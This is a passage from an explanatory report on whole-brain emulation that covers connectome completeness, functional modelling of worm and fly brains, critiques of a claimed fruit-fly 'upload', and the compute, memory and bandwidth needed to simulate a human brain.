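Cost per neuron is useful only for comparisons within one species and cell type. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that projects report errors, hours of human labour and computing operations per cubic micrometre, which would make results comparable across brains. They found past results too inconsistent to plot a reliable trend, because projects differed in image quality, computing power and which neurons they traced.

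The most informative number for forecasting human emulation is the hours of labour per cubic millimetre of mammal brain, measured on a completed volume. Splits and merges per millimetre of axon are also useful, but they need to be reported separately because software can reduce one by allowing more of the other. A third indicator is the number of fully proofread mammalian neurons, which is still only about 1,700 in the mouse sample and 100 in the human one. Automation is working if that number rises into the hundreds of thousands without a matching rise in staff.

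### What a "complete" connectome can leave out

In announcements, "complete" can mean that microscopes imaged all the tissue, that software segmented it, or that people checked every neuron. The mouse and human samples are complete only in the first two senses. Scientists proofread the neurons they wanted to study, so even the checked cells vary in completeness, as *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* warns.

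The fly connectomes are far better, but still not complete enough for an emulation. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the female's brain, while the published wiring diagram has a little over 50 million. The rest were doubtful detections or had at least one side on a fragment that nobody had attached to a neuron. Published analyses often also drop connections of only a few synapses.

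The version of the wiring diagram also matters. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* used an early release with 127,978 neurons, about 11,000 fewer than the later one. Most of the missing cells were photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Their absence probably made little difference to statistics about the whole network, but it would matter a great deal in a model meant to simulate vision.

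Accuracy tests can also miss errors. To check the female fly's brain, experts proofread 826 neurons a second time and measured how much each neuron's volume changed. A thin twig adds little volume but can carry many synapses, so a neuron may score well and still lack connections. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which maps another fly, labels neurons "backbone proofread" when people have checked their main branches. Its proofreaders also worked through loose fragments with more than 100 outgoing connections, starting with the largest. This finds the main circuits efficiently but leaves many small pieces unattached.

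The best measure of completeness is therefore the share of detected synapses that have a proofread neuron on both sides. Raising this share takes more work near the end. When *Autoproof* attached its 200,000 fragments to the male fly's neurons, the equivalent of four years' work, the connectome's completion rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

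## Data processing: from wiring diagram to working model

Even a flawless connectome would still need functional modelling, the second stage of data processing, before a computer could run it.

### What the wiring leaves open

Synapse counts are only a rough guide to a connection's strength, because the real effect also depends on the synapses' receptors and recent use.

Whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory is also uncertain. Software can guess a neuron's transmitter from the images, but it makes mistakes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a fly's memory centre, where the software labelled a large GABA-releasing neuron as releasing acetylcholine. As a result, the neuron excites surrounding cells in the model that it should inhibit. Even the right label may not settle whether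 a connection excites or inhibits. In flies, glutamate can do either, depending on the receptor. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that some mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters.

Neurons also differ in how easily they fire and how long an input affects them. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) notes that such differences can make identical circuits behave differently and different circuits behave alike. Neuromodulators change these properties from hour to hour, so one wiring diagram contains many possible circuits. A scan also captures the synapses at only one moment, without the rules by which experience changes them.

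### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

In the 2024 fly-brain model, every neuron follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

- v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane.
- V_rest is the voltage without any input, −52 millivolts.
- g is the input that has arrived and not yet faded, in millivolts.
- T is the time the membrane takes to lose most of a disturbance, 20 milliseconds.
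- τ is the time an input takes to fade, 5 milliseconds.

When another neuron's spike arrives, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, or drops by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, v returns to −52 millivolts, and the neuron does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike at time zero, which makes g jump by g₀. The equations then give

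v − V_rest = g₀ × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)) / 3,

with t in milliseconds. The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 0.157 × g₀ above rest, and then leaks away. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so one spike has to arrive through at least 162 synapses to make the neuron fire. With 100 synapses, g₀ is 27.5 millivolts, and the outcome depends on what else arrives:

| Input | Highest voltage | Result |
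|---|---|---|
| One spike through 100 excitatory synapses | −47.7 mV | Silent |
| A second such spike 30 ms later | −46.3 mV | Silent, because most of the first has leaked away |
| A second such spike 5 ms later instead | −45 mV | Fires about 3 ms after the second spike arrives |
| The same pair, plus a spike through 40 inhibitory synapses along with the second | −45.3 mV | Silent |

In the last case the neuron misses its threshold by only 0.3 millivolts. If the software had mislabelled the inhibitory cell, the model neuron would have fired.

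Models that include ion channels, such as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, can reproduce more kinds of behaviour, but they have more unknown values for each type of cell.

### How modellers fill in the missing values

One way to set the electrical properties of neurons in the model is to use cell types. An experimenter measures a few neurons of one type with an electrode, and modellers give the same values to every neuron of that type in the connectome. This saves a lot of work, but it removes differences between cells of the same type, including any that came from experience.

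Gene expression gives another clue, because the genes active in a cell show which receptors and channels it can make. Researchers have used it to estimate whether connections in the worm *C. elegans* are excitatory or inhibitory. However, gene expression can mislead. In one example from Randi and colleagues, a temperature-sensing neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner through glutamate, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also releases a peptide (a small protein-like signalling molecule).

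The third way is to fit the model to recordings of a living brain. Modellers run the model, compare its activity with the recording and adjust the values until they match. Electrodes record single spikes precisely, but only from cells near the probe. Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. It covers many more cells but is usually too slow to separate individual spikes. Voltage imaging uses light to detect single spikes, but covers a smaller area than calcium imaging.

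According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now record several thousand, while voltage imaging has gone from hundreds to tens of thousands. Calcium imaging now covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, or about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, less than 2 percent of the neurons in its brain. Few projects have recorded an animal's neural activity and then mapped the same animal's wiring, so modellers often have to combine one animal's wiring with another's activity.

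Even good recordings may not identify the right parameter values. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, doubling the strength of every synapse and also doubling the distance from rest to threshold leaves the timing of every spike unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because the two models behave identically, but other ambiguities are not. Suppose neuron A excites neuron C both directly and through neuron B. If A and B always fire together in the recording, a model with a strong direct path and a weak indirect one fits the data as well as the reverse. The two models behave differently only when B falls silent while A still fires, perhaps because the animal is hungry or has learned something.

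Experimenters can resolve such cases by switching B off with light (optogenetics) and seeing what C does. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that disturb neurons as well as passive recordings. Experimenters cannot do this in people at anything near the scale of a whole brain.

### The test case: *C. elegans*

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* noted in 2011 that the original map had a major gap among the ventral cord neurons. Several models now reproduce particular behaviours, such as crawling, but none reproduces everything the worm does.

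A worm researcher argued in *MIT Technology Review* that this record shows a map of connections isn't enough to simulate a nervous system. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes preserving brains for possible later emulation. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, he called the argument "incredibly misleading" and said the worm is hard to simulate because not enough is known about it. The two positions are compatible, since the wiring alone isn't enough but the missing facts may still be measurable.

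Randi and colleagues engineered worms in which each neuron responded to a pulse of light and glowed when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. They got results for 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or about 6 percent, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

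They then tried to predict these responses from the wiring, using a simulation with synapse counts from the connectome, signs from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with stronger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, R² was below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have done better. The team next fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

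Signalling outside synapses is part of the explanation. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release peptides and some other chemicals in the normal way. Fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. The comparison also revealed 53 pairs that seem to communicate entirely outside synapses, about as fast as other pairs.

The experiment rules out the easy version of functional modelling for the worm, in which researchers take a connectome, add standard equations and get the right activity. It doesn't show that wiring is useless. The worms were immobilised, and their engineered genes made them sluggish even when free to move. Wrong assumptions about timing could also have made the simulation less accurate. Randi and colleagues think peptide signals may be slower or weaker in mammals, because released peptides have further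 to travel in a larger brain.

The measured responses predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than any model the team built from wiring. This suggests that measuring function directly works, at least for a brain as small as a worm's. Nobody could repeat the experiment on a human brain, because it has too many pairs of neurons. Modellers have also been slow to use the results. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, describes a worm model that still leaves out signals outside synapses.

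### What the fly model's 91 percent measures

The fly results look much better. The model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) has one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues tuned it so that strong sugar input drove the motor neuron MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

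Most of the 164 predictions behind the often-quoted 91 percent accuracy figure were yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it stops the fly from feeding.

The largest group of predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types. The researchers activated each type in the model and checked whether MN9 fired, then activated the same type in real flies with light and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of those caused it. The model was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types caused any movement, so predicting no movement every time would have been 87 percent accurate. On the remaining 58 predictions outside the screen, the model was correct about 49 times, or 84 percent.

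Some of those predictions were impressive. Earlier work suggested that a little-understood class of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons would fail to excite a grooming neuron despite having 78 synapses onto it, and this was also correct.

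The model fails in some cases because its neurons are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real fly, one inhibitory cell type causes feeding, probably by silencing a second inhibitory cell that otherwise suppresses the feeding circuit. The model misses this because the second cell was never active. The model also gets the effect of one cell type wrong that seems to work by releasing peptides. When the team assumed that glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

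The 91 percent doesn't measure how much of the fly's behaviour the model reproduces or how accurate its neurons' activity is. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong. Later publicity presented the figure as both. A promotional page from Eon Systems says the model "matched the real fly's neural responses with 91% accuracy", and the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote of "91% behavior accuracy". A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not work out what that meant. The company's original announcement, which Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduces, gives 95 percent for predicting motor behaviour, which matches the figure for the screen alone.

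### Adding a nerve cord and a body

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues tested how well the same equations and values worked in a larger network. They used a connectome of a different female fly that includes the nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and did no training. Before testing, they wrote down success criteria for 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew. They also ran each test on a rewired network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners.

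Seven of the 15 pathways met the criteria in the original network and failed in the rewired one, as they should. Most of the others failed for identifiable reasons. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump excites a leg muscle's motor neuron partly through gap junctions, which the connectome doesn't include. When the researchers added an electrical connection by hand, the pathway worked. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2 percent of their target's input.

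They then connected the network to a simulated body with two fixed rules. One turned smells and approaching objects into sensory neuron firing, and the other turned motor neuron firing into steps. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour. They reached 95 percent of the sources on average, compared with 18 percent for the rewired network and 7 percent for a random walk at the same speed. Flies that replayed the leg commands with their senses switched off reached only 2 percent, so the original flies were steering by smell and not following a lucky path.

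The wiring was enough for the simulated fly to find food, but its responses to smell were still unrealistic. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent of the neurons that store odour memories respond to any one smell. In the model, 68 percent did, and different smells activated nearly the same ones. The researchers brought the proportion into the natural range by cutting one class of synapse to 15 percent of its strength, a value they adjusted to match recordings. To learn to avoid a particular smell, the simulated fly also needed a learning rule, which they took from other experiments.

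### Eon's virtual fly

Eon had already joined the 2024 brain model to a virtual body in March 2026, and Andregg announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program sends sensory input to the brain model every 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few output neurons and moves the body accordingly.

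| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between brain neurons | The fly connectome |
| Signs of the connections | Transmitters predicted from the images |
| Neuron equations | The 2024 model, with the same values for every neuron |
| Vision | A separate network with wiring from the connectome and trained values, which barely affects behaviour |
| Links from senses to brain and from brain to body | Chosen by hand |
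| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | An existing simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan |
| Nerve cord | Missing |

The brain model therefore determines when to walk, turn, groom or eat, while other software computes how. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do much of what that software does. A new map of the whole nervous system shows control of behaviour spread over many local circuits, which suggests that the cord matters even more than biologists had assumed (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

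Critics objected that the video would look much the same without the connectome. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the brain with a short script that grooms if there is dust, eats if there is sugar and otherwise walks forward. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the trained controllers can turn even noisy signals into normal steps, and that the surroundings may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

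The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton's team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The simulated body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, partly agreed and said he might prefer to call the system a digital twin or an embodied model.

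Even some of Eon's advisers were unhappy. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hayworth, who advised the company privately, had warned it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

Eon's technical post is much more careful than its promotional page, which promises "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning." In the post, Eon openly describes the trained controllers and hand-chosen links, and says the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour. Judged by the technical post, the demonstration is a useful piece of engineering that adds little evidence about functional modelling. The October study answers Turaga's question better because it included a rewired brain and trained no controllers, though it tested a different system.

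### Networks trained on tasks or recordings

Researchers can also fill in the missing values by training the model, as they did for the network behind Eon's visual display. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system from the connectome. They set the 734 unknown values by training the network to detect motion, on the assumption that evolution had tuned the real circuit for a similar task. The trained network predicted how many real neurons respond to moving images, without using recordings of those neurons in training.

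The team trained 50 networks, which didn't all end up with the same solution. Liu points to one type of motion-sensing cell that preferred opposite directions in two groups of these networks. The two groups had nearly identical average errors on the task, at 5.297 and 5.316, so only a recording from the real cell could show which group worked like a fly.

Other researchers use the connectome mainly as a good network structure for machine learning. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the connectome of the whole fly brain into a trainable controller for a simulated body, and it needed less training than networks with other structures. This is evidence that the wiring is well suited to moving a fly's body, but the parameters the controller learned need not resemble the fly's own.

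A Stanford University project moves further from emulation because it doesn't use a connectome. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. They will use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active brain tissue. Private donors are paying for the work, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the budget. The article notes doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful the model would be to science.

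Both methods measure the combined activity of thousands of neurons or more. A model trained on them may learn to predict what a scanner would show when someone watches a film, but no part of it will correspond to an individual neuron or synapse. In the 2008 roadmap's terms, it would be a simulation. Such a model might well sell, for instance in medicine, but its success would be weak evidence about how soon anyone could copy a worker's skills from a scan.

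### Judging a claimed emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still lacks standard criteria for evaluating emulations. Five tests cover most of what a buyer or forecaster needs to know, and the fly models of 2024 to 2026 have passed only some of them:

| Test | Shiu and colleagues | Minnick and colleagues | Eon Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen stimuli | Mostly passed, for feeding and grooming | 7 of 15 known pathways passed | No results reported |
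| Lesions | Mostly passed, for a few feeding neurons | Tried in the model only | No results reported |
| Learning | Absent | One kind, after an adjustment | Absent |
| Individual differences | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shuffled wiring | 1 of 100 shuffled networks worked | 18% of odour sources reached, against 95% | No results reported |

The model should predict responses to stimuli that weren't used to fit it. Tests should cover different internal states, since a hungry fly and a full one react differently to sugar. They should compare brain activity as well as behaviour, because a simulated body trained to move realistically can produce the right behaviour even when the brain model is wrong.

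In a lesion test, removing a neuron from the model should have the same effect as silencing it in the animal. This test catches models that produce the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism. In the water-taste circuit, Shiu and colleagues silenced six neuron types that were necessary for drinking in the model, and five were also necessary in the animal.

**Learning.** The model should change with experience as the animal does, and keep what it has learned. This may be the most important test for paid work.

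**Shuffled wiring.** If a network with shuffled connections does as well as one with the real wiring, the behaviour came from somewhere else, such as the body or the training. In a model of the fly larva's brain, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) found that the number and weight of connections largely determined the overall response, while the exact wiring determined where each input went. A test that measured only total activity could therefore miss the effect of shuffling.

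The comparison can also be unfair to the scrambled wiring, because modellers often tune the unknown values until the real wiring works and then use the same values for both. The 1-in-100 result for the 2024 fly model has this weakness, because the team set the synapse strength using the same feeding response that it then tested.

Liu shows how much the choice of parameter values can matter. In a model of odour learning in the fly, the real wiring gave an accuracy 0.09 higher than one kind of scrambled wiring, even when each version had its own best values. When Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from real flies, the real wiring's accuracy was 0.09 lower. At the most realistic setting, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all. Since flies do learn, the fault must lie in the model. Other results held in every version of the comparison, including the benefit of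 separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment.

**Individual differences.** An emulation of one animal's brain should behave more like that animal than like others of its species. Researchers could test this by training two flies to avoid different smells, scanning both brains, and asking someone who doesn't know which scan is which to match each model to its fly. Nobody has reported doing this for a whole brain. The fly models use averaged or standard values, and the worm measurements combine 113 animals, so both describe a typical member of the species. An emulation meant to start with a particular worker's skills would have to pass this test, but a generic human model wouldn't need to if it could learn a job from scratch.

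## Simulation capacity: running the model

A model that passed all five tests would still be only a very long list of numbers, with rules for updating them. To run it, a computer needs three things:

- **Operations per second.** Processors have to do the arithmetic in the neurons' and synapses' equations. The usual unit is FLOPS, or floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second.
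- **Memory.** The computer has to hold the current state of every neuron and synapse where the processors can reach it quickly.
- **Bandwidth.** Data has to move from memory to the processors, and spikes have to travel between processors.

A shortage of any one leaves the other two partly idle. People usually quote only the first because supercomputer rankings use it, but it is often the least important of the three for a brain model.

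### Estimates for each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the load at each level by multiplying the number of parts to update, the operations per part and the updates per second. They assumed a human brain running at its natural speed.

| Level | Parts to update | Updates per second | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity | 10¹³ connections | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
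| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10,000 | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| 7. Proteome | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
| 8. States of complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10,000 | 10²⁷ | 100 million |
| 9. Positions of complexes | 10²¹ states | 1 million | 10³⁰ | 1 billion |
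| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion |

Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for levels 3 to 9. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about biology rather than computers. Moving from level 4 to level 5 increases the memory required by only a quarter but multiplies the operations per second by 10,000.

These are order-of-magnitude figures. At ten operations per connection, the level 4 entries multiply to 10¹⁹, but Sandberg and Bostrom printed 10¹⁸. They thought such differences mattered little, because a tenfold increase in the load would delay an emulation by only about five years.

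### Counting operations

Zanichelli and colleagues based their own estimates on a method from a 2014 paper by Skocik and Long. The method counts the arithmetic operations needed to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity, then scales up to the whole brain. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which includes ion channels, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. The count also depends on the time step, because coarser steps require fewer operations but can place spikes at the wrong time.

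Zanichelli and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of model. The simpler kind has integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades smoothly. The other has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons of five compartments each, with synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither can form lasting memories, and both omit neuromodulators and glia, so even the second doesn't set an upper limit on the computing power needed.

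They found that one modern graphics processor (GPU) could simulate a worm or fly brain, a small cluster could simulate a mouse brain, and a human brain would need a very large cluster. The table also gives a rough operation count for a simple model that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, at ten operations per update. The worm's synapse count comes from *Research Report* (2025), the web edition of the same work, and the mouse's synapse count assumes half a billion synapses per cubic millimetre.

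| Animal | Synapses | Operations per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 6,200 | 6 × 10⁸ | One GPU |
| Fruit fly | 50 million | 5 × 10¹² | One GPU |
| Mouse | 250 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | About 20 GPUs |
| Human | 170 trillion | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | About 20,000 GPUs |

The GPU numbers for the mouse and human come from Schons, who estimates 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a mouse and about 10¹⁹ for a human. The rough count is within a factor of five of both estimates.

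Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second is mostly unnecessary, because a synapse that receives no spike needs little computation. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which is once a second if each neuron fires once a second. Estimates of the computing power needed for the same level of detail can therefore differ 10,000-fold solely because they assume different software.

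### A simple human model

Suppose a human model has 170 trillion synapses, each receives one spike a second, and each arrival takes ten operations. The load is

170 trillion × 1 × 10 = 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Updating 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons adds up to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of about 5 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so five could in principle do all the arithmetic. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) likewise argues that the task may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level model is enough.

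Memory is a much bigger problem. At four bytes per synapse, the model needs 680 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses takes 8,500 chips.

Even four bytes per synapse is optimistic, because numbering 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits and four bytes hold only 32. The program would need a shorthand just to record where each connection leads. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes, which doubles the total to 1,360 terabytes, and a learning rule would need more. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest simulation so far, which needed at least 4,608 nodes (separate computers) of China's LineShine supercomputer. Those nodes have about 2,650 terabytes of memory, or up to 27 bytes for each of the model's 100 trillion synapses.

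Reading the data is also slow. If a processor must fetch four bytes for every arriving spike, the whole machine has to read 680 terabytes a second. One H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so this would take roughly 200 chips, all reading at full speed. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but this model needs only 2.5 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

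Spreading the model over 8,500 chips then creates a communication problem. Each chip would hold about 10 million neurons, and each neuron has about 2,000 synapses. If the receiving neurons were scattered at random, every spike would have to reach about 1,760 chips, and each chip would send about 18 billion small messages a second. Programmers can reduce this traffic by keeping connected neurons together, since most of the brain's connections are local.

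Small messages waste a network's capacity. On LineShine, the average message was 357 bytes, but network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages going the same way. They also used the time real signals take to travel along axons. In their model, a spike takes effect an average of 76 time steps after it occurs, so the computer can send it while other calculations continue. Together, these changes made the simulation 59 to 262 percent faster than it was with standard communication software.

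Another way to measure communication is in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer follows links through a network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites a comparison of eight supercomputers that achieved 1 to 2 billion TEPS per trillion FLOPS. If each spike arriving at a synapse counts as one link, the human model needs 170 trillion TEPS. A machine with that ratio would need a rating of 85 to 170 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, which is 50 to 100 times what the synapses' arithmetic requires.

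The LineShine simulation similarly used only 1.1 percent of its nodes' arithmetic capacity. It sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on nodes with a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

### How more detailed neurons change the answer

Dividing each neuron into compartments increases the arithmetic required much more than the memory. The next table assumes that each compartment uses Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which take 1,000 operations per millisecond, and stores ten four-byte variables. It also assumes the same 680 terabytes for synapses.

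| Compartments per neuron | Operations per second | H100s for arithmetic | H100s for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple point neuron | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 | 8,500 |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | 430 | 8,700 |
| 200 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 860,000 | 440,000 |

Using five compartments per neuron hardly increases the size of the machine, because chips bought for their memory have spare arithmetic capacity. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 200 compartments per neuron. If a handful of compartments is enough, as many modellers think, dendrites will add little to the cost of the hardware.

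The last row has about as many compartments as the roadmap's level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom's total of 10²² is roughly ten times higher because they in effect allow 1,000 operations per tenth of a millisecond. Event-driven software helps less here, since the voltages in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron change continuously, even between spikes.

### The largest simulations so far

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Main omissions |
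|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Real wiring between neurons; most of the synapses |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | The rest of the brain; one animal's wiring |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Real wiring between neurons; all learning |

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the Fudan model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain in tests at firing rates of 7 to 30 spikes a second. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts it at about 10 hours of computing for 5 minutes of brain activity. At that speed, simulating an eight-hour working day would take 40 days. The model was slow mainly because GPUs had to wait for spikes from one another. Human neurons mostly fire less often than the model's did, so a run at realistic rates should be somewhat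 faster.

Simulations have become much faster. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier run on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. To compare runs of different sizes, a forecaster can multiply the number of synapses by the brain time simulated and divide by the computing time. By this measure, the K computer run simulated 4.5 billion synapse-seconds per second of computing, and the Fudan model simulates 400 to 740 billion, about 90 to 160 times as many. A human model with 170 trillion synapses would need another 230- to 420-fold improvement to run in real time.

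LineShine can't be placed on this scale because Feng and colleagues report the computing time but not how much brain time they simulated. Their run does show that a machine can hold a model with 100 trillion synapses. When they expanded the machine from 144 nodes to 18,432 and enlarged the model along with it, the main stage of the simulation kept 91 percent of its efficiency.

The mouse run had far fewer neurons but much more detail inside each one. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* describes a biophysical model of the whole mouse cortex at rest. Scientists at the institute built it with Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications and other Japanese groups. Each Fugaku node handled about 62 neurons, while each LineShine node handled 4.7 million. The machines and speeds differ, so the comparison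 gives only a rough idea of how much computing power detailed neurons can need.

### A brain-sized simulation is not an emulation

Both human-scale models have as many neurons as a human brain, but neither is a copy of anyone's brain, so running them did not emulate a brain.

Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 blocks and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how likely it is to connect to each of the others. That gives at most about 400 million connection probabilities, or one for every 250,000 synapses. The program drew each synapse's strength and delay at random from a bell curve. The researchers left out plasticity because biologists don't know enough to set the learning rules for a whole brain. Such a model could not contain a real person's memories, because the scans did not record them.

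The Fudan model also started from MRI scans. Its developers adjusted it until its predicted brain-scan signals correlated with real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. Each point in those scans averages the activity of many neurons, so models with very different wiring could match the scans equally well.

Random wiring can also reduce the memory a simulation needs. LineShine's synapses never change, so the program can regenerate them from a short random seed instead of storing them. In tests on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. An emulation could not regenerate its synapses this way, because they would hold measured values that no seed can reproduce, and those values would change as it learned. Brain-sized simulations can therefore understate the memory an emulation needs.

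They also omit the computing needed to fit a model to data before anyone runs it. Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable basis for estimating how much computing this takes.

### Supercomputers and AI clusters

The American supercomputer El Capitan can do 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. The simple human model would use about 0.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity and 13 percent of its memory. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size of xAI's original Colossus, has about 8,000 terabytes and could do 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. Such machines are already large enough for a level 4 human model, even with several times more memory per synapse, although communication might keep it from running in real time.

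The two machines' speeds are not directly comparable. Supercomputer rankings count high-precision operations, while AI companies usually quote low-precision ones, which chips can do much faster. Nobody has established how much precision an emulation needs, particularly for learning, where many small changes to a synapse have to add up correctly.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that storing a brain model would be easier than running it in real time. For simple neuron models, memory and communication are now the harder part, because arithmetic has improved much faster. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for bandwidth between chips. Over ten years, those rates multiply processing speed by 243, memory bandwidth by about 10, and bandwidth between chips by about 5. Memory capacity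 has also lagged, with El Capitan having about 42,400 times the processing speed of Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

The roadmap forecast that a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019 if supercomputer prices kept falling at their earlier rate, or by 2042 if prices followed the trend for ordinary computers. A leading supercomputer costs about $600 million, so at El Capitan's speed a million dollars buys about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is some 350 times less than the optimistic forecast but close to the cautious one, which predicted 10¹⁵ by 2023. AI chips provide more arithmetic for the money at low precision, but the extra arithmetic is of little use when memory access limits the model's speed.

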